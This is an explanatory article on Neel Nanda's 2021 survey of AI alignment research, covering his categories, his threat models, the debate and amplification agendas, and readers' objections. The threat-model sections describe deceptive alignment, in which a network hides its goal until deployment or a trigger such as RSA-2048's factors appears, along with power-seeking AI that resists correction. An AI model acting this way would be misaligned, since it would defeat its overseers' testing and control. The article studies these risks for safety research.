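# Neel Nanda's "My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape"

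## What the overview is and how it sorts alignment research

Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) is a guide to research on making advanced artificial intelligence safe. Nanda wrote it for readers who could see why the problem might matter but did not know what researchers in the field did, or why their work looked so different. For example, one person writes papers on decision theory while another trains language models to summarise text. Nanda sorts the work by people's reasons for doing it. He published a summary and one full instalment, and left the rest as a public draft.

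AI alignment usually means the problem of making powerful AI pursue what people want. Researchers disagree about what would count as "human-level" or "transformative" AI, so Nanda uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a catch-all for "the kind of powerful AI that we care about". Alignment researchers worry about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

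Nanda uses "alignment" more broadly than most. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Nanda had cross-posted the summary, a reader called Mauricio objected to using the term for cases where every AI does what its user wants but disaster follows because the users cannot coordinate. Nanda replied that he aimed to reduce the risk from powerful AI through whatever technical research he could do, so he counted research that helps many people and AIs cooperate. Mauricio preferred to keep the word for cases where somebody aligns something, but thought the difference was mostly semantic and granted that aligning groups of AIs with groups of people might qualify. Even so, the strictest definition would exclude one of Nanda's three main accounts of catastrophe from the overview.

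### From course project to abandoned draft

The overview began as Nanda's capstone project in the first AGI Safety Fellowship, a course that Richard Ngo organised and Evan Hubinger facilitated. The front matter of the long draft, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, dates from an early stage of the project. When he wrote it, Nanda was an intern at DeepMind who had been trying to get into the field for a few months. He had spent about 20 hours on the text and shown it to about 20 people, and he warned that he was "pretty new to this field, and definitely misunderstanding a bunch of things".

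By the time Nanda published the summary, the hours had risen to about 70 and the number of readers to more than 30. He was early in his career and had just joined the AI company Anthropic to work on interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. He said he had written the document before taking the job and that the views were his own. He later moved to Google DeepMind and was a core contributor to its account of the subject, Shah, Irpan and colleagues' *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

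Both published posts in the series are from 2021, though the series is sometimes dated 2022. They appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose index page *Threat Models (AI)* dates the summary, subtitled "A Bird's Eye View", to 15 December 2021 and the full instalment, "Threat Models", to 25 December. Nanda had hoped to finish the remaining instalments over Christmas, but none followed, and he eventually added a note to both posts saying that the sequence would probably never be completed.

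The overview now consists of a summary of about 4,000 words, a single instalment, and a draft of about 25,000 words. At the top of the draft, Nanda now describes it as partly published, with the rest "abandoned, extremely out of date". His fuller reasoning on most of the topics is only in the draft, along with some distinctions he never included in a published post. Parts of the draft are older than the summary, so where the two differ, the summary is the better guide to what he thought in December 2021.

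### Five reasons for doing the research

Earlier surveys already existed, and Nanda recommended several, among them Paul Christiano's breakdown of the field and a literature review by Rohin Shah. He wanted to add the motivations. In the summary Nanda distinguishes five approaches:

1. *Addressing threat models.* A threat model is a specific account of how AGI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Researchers keep one in mind and work on whatever would help to prevent it. Nanda covers three: AI that seeks power in pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, AI that optimises easily measured stand-ins for what people want, and failures of coordination in a world with many AGIs.
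2. *Agendas to build safe AGI.* An agenda is a research programme meant to end in a concrete plan for building the thing safely. Nanda again picks three: iterated distillation and amplification, debate between AIs, and assistance games.
3. *Robustly good approaches.* Nobody knows how AGI will arrive or what exactly will go wrong, so some researchers prefer work that looks helpful in many possible futures. Interpretability is Nanda's main example, alongside robustness (getting systems to behave well in unfamiliar conditions) and forecasting.
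4. *Deconfusion.* People who take this view think the field does not yet understand its own basic notions, such as agency, goals and alignment itself. Work built on muddled notions may be useless, so they do conceptual work first.
5. *Field-building.* How much alignment research gets done depends on how many people do it. If the right questions will only become clear a few years before AGI, the best preparation may be a large community of capable researchers who are ready by then.

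Nanda devoted most of the overview to threat models and agendas, which he found the most interesting and varied. He separately discussed four beliefs about AGI, such as how soon it will come, that make people favour one approach over another.

Where a piece of work belongs depends on the researcher's reason for doing it, not on the technique or the employer. Two people could run the same interpretability experiment for different reasons. If one does it because understanding neural networks seems useful whatever happens, that is robustly good work. If the other does it to catch a network that is hiding its real goal, that is work on a threat model. In the draft, Nanda, who later worked under Chris Olah at Anthropic, also lists Olah's interpretability research among his favourite examples of field-building, because it gave researchers from outside a way in. He cautions there that assistance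 games describe the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and some of the people at CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, while others at CHAI study quite different things for their own reasons.

Sorting by motive puts some work in several categories at once, which Nanda accepted. He called the field messy and doubted that any set of categories would match its real divisions. He did not mention that he sometimes sorts work by his own reason for valuing it rather than by the researchers' motives. For example, he places research on algorithmic fairness and explainable AI under a threat model because he thinks it is relevant to the problem of bad stand-ins, though he notes that most of the people who do it do not have the long-term future in mind. Sorting this way is more practical, since hardly anyone can check a stranger's motives, but it also means that the categories partly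 reflect one newcomer's judgement of what each line of work is good for.

### A patch for many paths, or a plan for one

Threat models and agendas are the hardest categories to separate, because someone with an agenda usually has a particular danger in mind too. The summary does not resolve this. In the draft, Nanda calls the line "fairly blurry" and distinguishes the two by how specific a view the researcher takes of how AGI will come about. Researchers pursuing an agenda plan one particular path to AGI that would avoid the danger, while those addressing a threat model, in his sense, develop patches or techniques that could work on many different paths.

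Nanda wanted people to work both on plans for a single path to AGI and on patches. A plan for a single path is unlikely to succeed, because it is hard to identify a path that will work and the world may take another. But someone will have to make such a plan eventually, and even one that nobody adopts gives researchers something specific to check for safety problems. In 2021, AGI seemed distant to Nanda, and he thought people should be very unsure how they would reach it, which favours tools like patches that do not depend on the path. He treated this choice as separate from the one between theory and experiment. Researchers can reason about a threat model on paper or build small examples of it in real systems, and they can design an agenda or test it on the best models available.

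Together, the criterion and the definition of robustly good work give the scheme more structure than the list of five suggests. Work on a threat model needs a definite story about what goes wrong but can stay vague about how people build AGI, while an agenda needs a definite story about how they build it. Somebody who trusts neither story has a reason to do robustly good work. These are differences of degree. Nanda says so about threat models and robustly good approaches, noting that most work of either kind also does some good by the standard of the other.

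### Three hard cases

Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment team when Nanda was writing, proposed recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an AI's behaviour, so that a person doesn't have to judge every step of training. Leike's idea was to break a task too complex for people to judge into smaller pieces, train a reward model for each piece, and combine these into a reward for the whole task. Nanda classifies this as a patch for the problem of bad stand-ins because better reward models would help on many paths to AGI, though he concedes in the draft that it is arguably a plan for building safe AGI.

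The criterion permits this, but the result is awkward. In the same draft, Nanda reports often hearing that recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification are closely related ways of breaking a hard question into smaller ones, and that a problem that stops one of them from producing safe AGI would probably stop the others. He did not fully understand this claim and had not seen anyone defend it in public. If the claim is right, his sorting separates recursive reward modelling from the two approaches most closely related to it, debate and iterated amplification, which both count as agendas.

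Learning from human feedback is a simpler technique. People judge a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Nanda places this, too, under the threat model about stand-ins, because it lets trainers reward anything a person can recognise, not only what they can write down as a formula. This placement fits the problem the technique addresses, but it fits people's motives for working on it less well. Nanda points out that companies have more short-term commercial reason to do this work than most alignment research. An engineer may use human feedback to make a product more helpful without having any catastrophe in mind.

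Assistance games are hard to classify as an agenda. Russell argues that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from how people behave. The published summary lists this as one of the three agendas, but Nanda says there that it focuses more on changing how the field thinks than on technical details. In the draft, he calls it a combination of field-building, work on specific threat models, and an agenda. By his own criterion, the agenda part looks the weakest. Russell and others have worked out some specific methods, but a new outlook for a whole discipline is not yet a plan for one path, and persuading other researchers to adopt it is field-building.

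Nanda was unsure of these placements. On 26 December 2021 a reader, Jamie Harris, asked whether the people who had commented on the text disagreed with its categories, and whether the result was a "reasonable but controversial" reading of the field or one that most would accept. Nanda guessed the former and listed what he was least sure of, including all three cases above. He thought he might have been wrong to make assistance games an agenda, wrong not to make recursive reward modelling one (perhaps only because he had not read enough about it), and wrong to put human feedback under stand-ins when it might deserve its own category. He also wondered whether to merge power-seeking AI with inner misalignment, where a trained system ends up with a goal other than its training objective, because he thought inner misalignment was the most likely way to get a power-seeking AI.

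In the same reply, Nanda says he had received hardly any feedback on the categories themselves, so the 30 or so readers can do little to vouch for the scheme. Most comments dealt with the content of individual sections, and he had mainly been trying to understand each person's view of their own area.

Harris also asked where the people and the money were. Nanda's rough answer was that much of the safety work at industry labs went into aligning large language models, mostly with tools like human feedback, and that this took a lot of capital and engineers' time. The other large groups he named were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which mostly did deconfusion, and CHAI, where he guessed that assistance games were the most common subject. So two of his four doubts concerned some of the best-staffed work in the field. Most of the remaining areas were fairly small.

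### Corrigibility and other omissions

In a comment on the LessWrong summary, Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, asked why the list of agendas left it out. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, or in a stronger version wants to help them do so. Nanda had introduced his three agendas as the ones he considered "most prominent". Holtman found a more modest explanation in the long draft, where Nanda said he had chosen the three he knew most about, had seen the most work on, and thought most worth a newcomer's time.

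Nanda agreed and moved the draft's wording into the post, along with a statement that the list was not meant to be comprehensive. Copies from before the change still contain "most prominent", and he kept that phrase in the section on threat models. He also explained that he included an agenda only if he understood it well enough to summarise it and could connect it with at least one researcher and some concrete work. He thought corrigibility failed the second condition because he had seen it only as a term to reason about or a property to aim for, never as a worked-out plan.

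Holtman found this surprising. MIRI and Christiano had both written concrete work on corrigibility, it is a major theme of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Holtman's own papers set out plans for a fairly stable form of it. Holtman was right on the narrow point, since those papers alone would meet the standard. But some of his evidence supports Nanda. By Holtman's account, Christiano expected corrigibility to emerge from an AI built according to his existing agenda, which was already on the list, and MIRI had abandoned its 2015 plans, so corrigibility was not an active agenda of its own for two of its best-known proponents. Nanda also hadn't overlooked the idea altogether, since he names Christiano's essay on corrigibility in the draft as a favourite example of deconfusion.

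Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, made another complaint in a comment on "Threat Models". He had in mind a definition that LessWrong attributes to Rohin Shah, under which a threat model ideally combines a development model of how people get to AGI with a risk model of how AGI then leads to catastrophe. Nanda had written almost entirely about risk. Shimi listed the development models he had expected: a "seed" AI that improves itself, AGI built with present-day methods, AGI modelled on the brain, and a collection of narrow AI services in place of one general system. He argued that leaving these out did not fit the aim of mapping the field, and he singled out Steve Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI.

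The draft partly addresses this objection, in separate places. One of the four beliefs it discusses concerns whether present methods will suffice, and its examples of deconfusion include Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services. It does not cover Byrnes's work. Nanda told another commenter that he had not read enough of that work to summarise it and that he meant no judgement of its quality. He had based the categories on what he heard people discussing and what he understood well enough to describe. He left out policy and governance for a similar reason, saying that he knew "embarrassingly little" about them.

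### Other guides to the field

Harris, who had read several books on the subject, said he could not have told these strands of research apart before reading the summary. At least one later guide, a two-part introduction to AI risk for the Effective Altruism Forum, adopted the scheme for much the same reason. Its writers considered dividing the field by its history, or along a spectrum from abstract theory to experiments on current systems. They used Nanda's division for most of their survey because they thought the most useful division would explain why researchers believe their work will help.

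In 2022, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* also listed Nanda's overview first among earlier surveys. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, spent about 75 hours on that survey, an effort close to Nanda's, according to Soroush Pour, host of the *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show*. The listing shows that the authors knew Nanda's overview, but it doesn't show that they built on it. *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by Kenton, Shah and colleagues on a DeepMind team, is weaker evidence still, because it refers readers to two other overviews of threat models without naming either in the text.

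Larsen's survey instead divides the field by research group. Its main table lists the problem each group is working on, its approach and its staff size, such as about two full-time researchers on one project and four to six people on another. A newcomer looking for a job would get more from that table than from Nanda's overview, though Nanda wrote in the draft that he would not advise readers on which organisations to apply to.

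## Three ways AGI could cause a catastrophe

Nanda finished only one part of the overview, which he published as an instalment called "Threat Models". He tried to reduce each model to a few assumptions, because people tend to find a detailed story more convincing even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true. He still thought a specific story was worth having, even a flawed one, because research on a technology that doesn't exist yet easily loses direction.

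### AI that seeks power

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument before modern machine learning took off. Nanda called it "treacherous turns" in the summary and in his draft's heading, after the moment when an AI that has been behaving well gains enough power to stop pretending. In the instalment he gave it a broader name, "power-seeking AI", and said that a deceptive takeover is only one way things could go wrong.

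The argument starts from an AGI that pursues a goal. Developers cannot shape an AI's goals precisely, and human values are complicated and vary between people, so the AI's goal will probably differ from what people want. Gaining resources and influence and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any large goal, so researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. An AI that plans better than people will find ways to achieve them that nobody has thought to block.

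Nanda warned that newcomers easily assume this must apply to every powerful AI. He listed four assumptions that might be enough to make the argument work, mostly borrowed from Rohin Shah's summary of Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which had circulated since 2021:

- *Advanced capabilities.* The system outperforms the best humans at some important tasks, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. A system no better than a typical person probably couldn't outwit the people trying to control it.
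- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Nanda was not very scared of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 because it did not do this.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its model of the world covers what it could do with power over people. Proposals for "STEM AI" try to avoid this by building a system that is good at maths, physics and chemistry but understands little about human psychology.
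- *Power-seeking misalignment.* In some situations, the system has an incentive to gain power against people's wishes.

As an invented example, suppose each assumption has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who finds each assumption this likely should therefore think the whole argument is slightly more likely to fail than to hold. A fifth assumption at 80% would lower the chance that all of them are true to about 33%.

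Carlsmith's own argument has six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems of this kind, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

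Nanda's four assumptions cover less than Carlsmith's premises, because they describe a dangerous system but leave out whether anyone would deploy it and whether its attempts to gain power would succeed. In Carlsmith's version, as Kenton and colleagues set it out, one premise is about power-seeking that causes, for example, over a trillion dollars of damage, and the next is about the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. Someone could therefore expect the damage but doubt the disempowerment. Kenton and colleagues consider this a strength of the format because it shows where people disagree.

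Nanda listed several criticisms of the argument. Simple versions treat intelligence as a mysterious ability to get things done. They often assume an AI that perfectly maximises some score, which describes neither modern AI systems nor people very well. In early versions, a human-level AI would also rewrite its own code and quickly become vastly more capable, but a system that needs long, expensive training is less likely to make such a jump.

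Nanda also criticizes the argument for assuming that all goals lead to power-seeking, but Bostrom and Steve Omohundro claimed this only of most goals, as Adam Shimi pointed out in the comments. One exception would be an AI that wanted to die as fast as possible, since it would have no use for power.

Nanda found the case "fairly persuasive" overall. The criticisms mostly apply to its older versions, since none of the four assumptions requires a perfect maximiser or a sudden jump in ability. Much of the research he lists under this model is meant to make the assumptions false. For example, an AI that cares only about its reward over the next minute has no reason to plan a takeover. Jessica Taylor's "quantilisers" look for the best course of action that is not too different from what a human would do.

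### Inner misalignment

Developers could choose the right training objective and still get an AI with a different goal. Nanda treats this as a special case of power-seeking AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gave the first clear account of the problem. People usually introduce it with an analogy to evolution.

Evolution selects organisms for how well they reproduce, but it produced humans who pursue things like food, status and pleasure. In the environment where humans evolved, pursuing these things led to plenty of children. Today, people pursue them while using birth control. Selection acted only on results in the old environment, so nothing forced humans to have reproduction itself as their goal.

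Training a neural network works in a similar way. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on the training data. The algorithm takes no account of how the network achieves this. If the network ends up pursuing a goal of its own, there are three main possibilities:

- *Inner alignment.* The network's goal is the same as the training objective.
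- *Proxy alignment.* The network's goal leads to the same behaviour as the objective during training but not elsewhere, as happened with humans and reproduction.
- *Deceptive alignment.* The network has a different goal but understands what its trainers want. It performs perfectly until they deploy it, then pursues its own goal.

Nanda thought that enough testing in varied simulations might reveal proxy alignment fairly easily. But to catch a deceptive network, testers would have to convince it that the tests were over. Paul Christiano's example of why this could be impossible uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two enormous primes. A network could behave well until it saw the primes, which testers could not fake because nobody had the computing power to find them.

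Nanda found much of the discussion confused, especially about what counts as an optimiser. He preferred to ask what happens when a network meets unfamiliar conditions. It may stop doing anything purposeful, it may competently pursue the intended goal, or it may competently pursue the wrong one. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal worried him most, since causing an existential catastrophe is hard. He then gave his own version of the core argument, in five steps:

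1. Training selects parameters mainly for good performance on the training data.
2. Many different sets of parameters perform about equally well. Nanda thought this trivially true, because networks have so many parameters.
3. Some of these networks run importantly different algorithms, and training could produce any of them. He found this much less obvious but plausible.
4. Some of those algorithms pursue a goal people would not want and still do well in training. He found this plausible in theory.
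5. Training is likely to produce such a network in practice. He called this step "a total unknown".

The first four steps show only that training could go wrong. Nanda gave one argument against the fifth and one for it. A network may hardly ever deceive its trainers, because it would have to work out that it is in training and model the people running it, which is difficult. But if the task requires a sophisticated model of the world anyway, and the network's goal is fairly random, then most possible goals would give it a reason to deceive. Shimi added a reason to worry more about deception if it arises, though not to think it more likely to arise. Training might not remove it, because a deceptive network that became more honest would act on its real goal and score worse.

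*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits its author's estimates from two years earlier for similar possibilities. The estimates were a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-trained models would be enough to cause catastrophic misalignment, and a 10–15% chance that further training would accidentally select a misaligned persona. The estimate was 20–25% for training on the outcomes of long tasks in the world, where gaining resources and power can help a system succeed. These are one person's judgements, but they suggest that the risk at the fifth step depends on the kind of training.

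Nanda nevertheless called the threat model "incredibly compelling", and it was a major reason he went into interpretability. This is consistent with his calling its likelihood unknown, because looking inside networks is one way to find out how likely it is.

### You get what you measure

Christiano described this threat model in the first part of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Nanda thought it was less developed than power-seeking AI, so he tried to build the strongest version he could.

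AI systems learn best when trainers can easily score many attempts, as with points in a video game. Most of what people care about is harder to score, so trainers use a proxy that is easier to measure. A government that wanted prosperity might tell an AI to maximise GDP, which leaves out life satisfaction. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the example of a robot policeman that lowers the crime rate by making crimes harder to report.

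The harder a system optimises a proxy, the more the proxy's flaws matter. OpenAI found this when it trained a language model to write summaries. The summaries were garbage when the model optimised fully for a learned estimate of human ratings, but very good when the researchers kept the model close to a version they knew was acceptable. Human ratings are themselves a flawed proxy, because people reward answers that fit their own mistakes and biases. A system with more accurate information can therefore lose reward by answering honestly.

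Companies already maximise profit, which takes no account of pollution, and this has not ended the world. Nanda's explanation is that societies notice the damage and correct it with taxes and laws. He gave three reasons why correction might fail for AI:

- *Pace.* Governments already struggle to regulate drones and social media, and AI could change faster.
- *Comprehensibility.* People need to see a problem before they can fix it. It took a long time to discourage smoking because lung cancer appears years later and not in every smoker. Nobody can easily see why an AI system does what it does either.
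- *Lock-in.* Even when everyone can see the harm, a technology may be too useful to give up. Fossil fuels are the obvious example, and human-level AI would be extremely useful.

Nanda thought that people's focus on metrics already did a lot of harm as well as good, and that AI would plausibly make the harm significantly worse. He found it "highly unclear" whether this would become an existential risk. The pandemic made him take the possibility more seriously because he saw errors he considered obvious go uncorrected.

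Mauricio argued that this is really a type of power-seeking AI. An economy that depends on AI may be unable to get rid of it, but people could still repair it, as YouTube did when it changed its recommendation system from maximising clicks to learning from human feedback. For a catastrophe to happen, something other than this dependence would have to stop people from fixing misaligned AI.

Mauricio considered five mechanisms proposed by the researcher Sam Clarke: short-term incentives, regulatory capture, ambiguity about whether anything is wrong, dependence on AI, and opposition from the AI systems. He thought only opposition from AI could make misalignment permanent, and that requires AI that seeks power. He had already noted in a comment on Nanda's summary that Christiano's original story includes millions of AI systems resisting large-scale attempts to fix the problem.

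Another commenter agreed that catastrophic versions of this threat model are a kind of misaligned power-seeking, the main way the problem gets locked in. Otherwise, bad proxies might stop people from using AI to improve things like governance, but the commenter considered that a missed opportunity and not an existential risk.

Mauricio's objection is strong against Nanda's account of lock-in, since Nanda's examples are technologies that are hard to abandon but may still be easy to improve. It is weaker against Nanda's point about comprehensibility, because it assumes that people will remain able to identify and fix the problems, which is part of what Nanda doubted. Markets might also add to the problem. If AI systems that mislead people make more money, companies will run more of them, even if none of the systems plans to gain power.

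### Coordination failures

Nanda was least confident about the third threat model, which he associated with Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Allan Dafoe. He had found little work that developed it and offered his own interpretation. It rests on a general view that cooperation produces much of the value in the world but is unstable, because each party can gain by leaving the costs to others. Today's institutions and norms keep it going. AI could undermine them in three ways:

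- *Pace.* AI systems may develop and think much faster than people can build new institutions.
- *Destabilisation.* AI may shift power between countries and companies, which rewards reckless moves by anyone who might come out on top. It could also make attack easier than defence, for example through cheap assassination drones.
- *Transfer.* Institutions that work on people may not work on AI. Nobody knows what law enforcement would look like for a system that can copy itself.

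Shimi thought that the danger in Critch's version came mostly from speed. Harmful economic processes already exist, but human fallibility and the law slow them down, and replacing people with AI would remove those constraints.

Competing AI systems might damage the environment until people could not live in it, even if no system aimed to harm anyone. This could happen because machines could operate in a much wider range of temperatures and atmospheres than humans can survive. Each system might even give some weight to avoiding the damage, but too little to stop contributing to it, much as countries keep burning fossil fuels. In another story, Critch's "production web", an automated economy keeps growing without making people better off, until nobody can understand it. Nanda was not very convinced by any particular story but found it plausible that the results could be extremely bad.

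Critch and Krueger's ARCHES paper (2020) treats the use of AI as delegation and distinguishes four cases by the number of people and AI systems involved:

| Problem | People | AI systems | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-single | One | One | Getting the AI to pursue what its operator wants, the usual alignment problem |
| Single-multi | One | Many | Agents that each act rationally can produce a bad result together |
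| Multi-single | Many | One | Deciding what the AI should do when its operators want different things |
| Multi-multi | Many | Many | Getting a good overall result when each operator may have many AIs |

Nanda concluded that the company that builds AGI is clearly responsible for the single-single problem, but nobody is responsible for the multi-multi one. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first AGI can probably run many copies straight away. The multi-multi problem would then arrive at almost the same time as the single-single one.

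The multi-multi case also led Mauricio to grant that this threat model might count as alignment. Even so, Nanda expected much of the useful work to be in policy. His main technical example was a research agenda on cooperative AI, mostly by DeepMind researchers who did not normally work on alignment.

### What researchers thought in 2020

In his summary, Nanda cites a survey of researchers who, on average, rated five threat models as equally plausible. He cites it again in the instalment and says that "you get what you measure" narrowly came first. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett report the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020, they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each scenario was to have happened.

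The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", so the statement in the summary is about right. The published results do not rank the five, so they cannot confirm the statement in the instalment. Astral Codex Ten, describing the unpublished full paper, reports that no scenario clearly came first. A narrow lead would not mean much, because answers for each scenario differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, and the median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

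The survey also makes power-seeking AI look less prominent than it was by splitting it across two of the five scenarios. These were a single superintelligence that takes over, and many AIs that seek influence and later fail catastrophically. Together they received roughly twice the probability of any of the other three scenarios, which were bad proxies, war and deliberate misuse.

The survey also provides some evidence against Mauricio's objection. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to exclude from the proxy scenario any case where either power-seeking scenario also occurred. The median was still at least 10%, so many respondents seem to have thought that bad proxies could be catastrophic on their own. But the scenario required only a permanent loss of "some influence" over the future, a lower bar than extinction.

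### How Google DeepMind sorts the risks

The 2025 Google DeepMind safety paper that Nanda helped to write sorts the risks differently from his overview, whose three threat models have no separate place for misuse. The paper's four categories are misuse, where a user intends harm; misalignment, where an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; mistakes, where an AI causes harm without realising it; and structural risks, where harm comes from many people and AIs interacting, with no single one at fault. Power-seeking AI falls under misalignment, and so does an AI that exploits a proxy it knows is wrong, which is close to what Mauricio wanted. If the AI does not know the proxy is wrong, the same failure counts as a mistake. Coordination failures count as structural risks, which the paper mostly leaves aside to focus on misalignment and misuse.

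This scheme depends heavily on what an AI knows, which is hard to establish if AI is mostly "an incomprehensible black box", as Nanda described it in 2021.

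## Three plans for building safe AGI

All three of Nanda's agendas are unfinished. In the published summary, Nanda calls them "a series of confusions to explore and assumptions to test". To judge such proposals, the draft borrows four questions from Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020):

- *Outer alignment.* If training produced the best possible system for its objective, would that system be aligned?
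- *Inner alignment.* Can developers be confident that training won't produce a system with a different goal?
- *Performance competitiveness.* Would the finished system do its work as well as less safe ones?
- *Training competitiveness.* Could a developer train it without falling far behind rivals who use less safe methods?

Nanda also asks what would keep each kind of system aligned once it became more intelligent than people.

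### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano's proposal, usually shortened to IDA, starts from a distinction between two kinds of learning. In narrow learning, a system learns to take particular actions, for example by imitating someone. In ambitious learning, it gets a goal and may pursue it however it likes. An imitator is less likely to find a surprising and harmful way to do its job, but it normally can't become much better than whoever it imitates. IDA is an attempt to get far beyond human ability using only narrow learning. Nanda explains it with the example of a personal assistant:

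1. *Start with something weak.* Developers train a system to imitate a human assistant. It is less capable than a person, so people can check that it is aligned.
2. *Amplify it.* They give a human assistant many copies of the system. The human splits each task into parts, hands them to the copies and combines the results. This group can do more than any one copy but is expensive to run.
3. *Distil it.* They train a new system to imitate the whole group. The new system is cheaper to run, though somewhat less capable.
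4. *Repeat.* The human gets copies of the new system, and the process starts again.

If each amplification adds more ability than the next distillation loses, the system keeps improving. It should also stay aligned, because the group that trains and checks each new system is always more capable than that system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on algorithmic problems and found that it could efficiently learn complex behaviour without external reward. Those problems are much easier to specify than the work of a personal assistant.

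Nanda considers outer alignment by assuming that distillation makes perfect copies. Amplifying a person once then produces a person who consults copies of themselves, and amplifying again lets each copy consult further copies. Repeating this forever gives an infinite tree of people known as HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Suppose each person thinks for five minutes and can consult ten copies. After two amplifications, the tree has one person at the top, ten below and a hundred below them, which makes 111 five-minute slots, or 9 hours 15 minutes of thought. A third amplification brings the total to 1,111 slots, or more than 92 hours, though each person still thinks for only five minutes.

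The main argument that HCH is aligned is that it consists entirely of aligned humans. In the draft, Nanda doubts that this is enough, since a group can behave differently from its members, and he thinks it's reasonable to question whether humans are aligned. He still thinks it matters whether the ideal system is aligned, because if it is, developers only have to prevent errors in real training from undermining that alignment. Otherwise, those errors would somehow have to make the system aligned.

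Whether HCH could match an unsafe AGI depends on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the claim that people can break any thinking into small pieces, such as five minutes of one person's work. Nanda at first thought this was obviously false, then decided it was subtler. Many problems can't be split into a few small pieces, but he found it hard to say what an unlimited number of pieces could achieve. Even if the hypothesis is true, IDA might need too much human labour or never get close to HCH. The research organisation Ought had run experiments on factored cognition, but Nanda believed it no longer did.

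He nevertheless called IDA one of the most compelling proposals for aligning AGI. Christiano didn't expect it to solve the whole problem, and Nanda thought it could be useful alongside other techniques.

By 2026, something like IDA's loop had become a common way to make models more capable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods in which a model generates solutions, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. These methods work best where solutions are easy to check, as in maths and programming. This is good evidence that a system can improve by learning from its own best work, but IDA is meant for tasks that have no such check. IDA's hardest claim to establish is that the system stays aligned from one round to the next. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that claim, though self-distillation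 lacks the human whom IDA puts in charge of every amplified group.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving proposes having two AIs argue for different answers to a question while a judge decides who wins. Training rewards them only for winning. If they are equally skilled and the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, the one with the true answer should usually win, even when both AIs are far more capable than the judge.

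According to the draft, this makes debate a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, like chess or Go. AlphaZero mastered such games by playing against itself, and debaters could train the same way. The judge hears only one of an enormous number of possible debates, but that one should be enough to judge by if both sides always choose their strongest argument.

Nanda thought the claim that truth is easier to defend was crucial but speculative. He wrote that it seems "pretty clearly false" judging by human debates, because the truth is often complicated and good rhetoric often wins. He was more hopeful about AI debates, since organisers could choose careful judges and use cross-examination. If a debater gradually changes what it means by a claim, its opponent can load an earlier copy of the debater and ask that copy what it meant.

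Theorists also use "cross-examination" to mean a procedure in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a single mistake. The judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that for a computation of *s* elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits.

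This result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake, which real debaters may not be able to do. In 2020, Beth Barnes, whose experiments on debate Nanda recommended, described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. The honest debater can quickly test whether the number is prime and learn that one of these claims must be false, but there is no known fast way to find out which.

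*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't need to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and the prover has to pick a claim where this estimate is too high or too low. If one claim in ten is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points, which earns the prover very little.

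The protocol works only if the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds despite small errors in its parts. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A corrected proof appeared in July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of finding an error. If the debater had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, a single error could overturn it, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol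 therefore makes a debater lose for relying on such a fragile argument, even if its conclusion is true.

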